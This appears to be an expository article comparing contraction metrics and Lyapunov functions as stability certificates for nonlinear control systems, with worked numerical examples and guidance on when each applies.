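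*Converse theorem on a contraction metric for a periodic orbit* (Giesl, 2018) studies a form of contraction that ignores displacements along the direction of motion. If all displacements perpendicular to the flow shrink throughout a closed, bounded, connected and forward-invariant set that contains no equilibrium, the set contains exactly one periodic orbit, and every trajectory in the set converges to it exponentially. The paper also proves the converse: every exponentially stable periodic orbit has such a metric on its whole basin, with a contraction rate as close as desired to the orbit's true convergence rate. Forni and Sepulchre generalise the idea by letting the designer choose which directions to ignore, which is useful when several machines have to synchronise with one another but not with a fixed schedule.

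### The advantages claimed for contraction

In their tutorial, Tsukamoto and colleagues list eight differences between contraction and Lyapunov theory, most of which favour contraction. They say they want to clarify when contraction is the best fit, not to replace other notions of stability.

They call the robustness analysis of contracting systems more intuitive, but also state that the Lyapunov analysis is the same when the target is exponentially stable. So the benefit comes from exponential convergence, which either certificate can prove. For dx/dt = −x³ + d, which converges more slowly than exponentially near zero, a disturbance of 0.001 can hold x at 0.1, a hundred times the size of the disturbance. For dx/dt = −x + d, the error would be 0.001. Contraction with a positive rate excludes systems like the first, which keeps the bounds simple but leaves those systems without a contraction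 certificate.

The listed advantage that contraction, unlike Lyapunov theory, needs no additional conditions for time-varying systems holds only if the metric bounds count as part of contraction theory. For dx/dt = x, the metric M = e^(−4t) satisfies the contraction condition at rate 1, although the trajectories move apart as e^t. The condition holds because the metric shrinks faster than the squared distance between trajectories grows, but the metric then has no positive lower bound a. Tran and colleagues also stress that the contraction inequality alone is not enough. The Lyapunov function V = e^(−4t)x² fails for the same reason, and a Lyapunov theorem excludes it with a similar bound. Contraction does save work when the reference moves, because the tracking error obeys a time-varying equation even if the system's own dynamics do not depend on time, while the contraction condition on the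 state covers all times at once.

The list also presents Lyapunov theory as proving incremental stability only through convergence to one given trajectory, which leaves out Angeli's Lyapunov function of two states. The better argument for contraction metrics is practical, since they are often easier to construct than such a function.

For limiting how strongly disturbances affect chosen outputs, Tsukamoto and colleagues contrast a linear matrix inequality in M with a partial differential inequality in V. This is a genuine advantage when designing a certificate, since the matrix inequality is convex in suitable variables. Once a candidate exists, the Lyapunov inequality is the easier one to check. Li and colleagues give a version for steps with a disturbance w:

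V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(k)) + ψ(w),

where κ is the fraction by which V falls in a step without disturbance, and ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds ν. V then settles at or below ν/κ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, that limit is 0.5, and if the inequality holds wherever V is below a threshold of at least 0.5, a trajectory that starts below the threshold stays below it under any allowed disturbance. One scalar inequality over x and w thus provides both a tube around the target and the invariant region.

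The last claim is that contracting parts combine easily. Tsukamoto and colleagues compare this with *passivity*, a Lyapunov method based on energy exchanged between parts, which they call unintuitive for hierarchies. But a weighted sum of Lyapunov functions can certify a cascade just as a weighted sum of squared lengths can. The remaining difference is that Lyapunov functions are tied to resting points. If the first part of a chain settles at a new value, the second part's resting point moves away from the minimum of its Lyapunov function. A contraction metric for the second part remains valid as long as the contraction condition holds for every value the first part can send.

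### When to use which

A Lyapunov function is the natural certificate for a machine that holds one known state, such as a hovering drone or a generator in balance. It is easier to verify than a contraction metric, and its sublevel sets define the region where the guarantee holds. It is also the only one of the two that works when the machine may settle at any of several points.

A contraction metric is worth the extra work when the reference changes from task to task, when a planner needs a tube around trajectories that have not been planned yet, or when a disturbance can shift the equilibrium to an unknown point. It also suits state estimators, which must track the system's actual trajectory. Engineers should try a constant metric before training a neural one. If the constant metric works, it also gives a tracking Lyapunov function for every reference.

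The two certificates can also be used in sequence. If a Lyapunov check proves convergence only to a small set around the target, a contraction metric, often a constant one computed from the linearised dynamics, can prove convergence from there to the target itself. This requires the set to be closed, connected and forward-invariant, and the contraction condition to hold throughout it.

In the example ẋ = x − x³ with disturbances of up to 0.05, every trajectory that starts between 0.5 and 2 enters the interval from 0.8 to 1.25 within 1.3 seconds and stays there. On that interval the identity metric contracts at rate 0.92 with no overshoot, so a disturbed trajectory and any undisturbed one end up within 0.054 of each other. V = (x − 1)² gives a tighter bound of 0.035 on the same interval, but only for the distance to the point 1.
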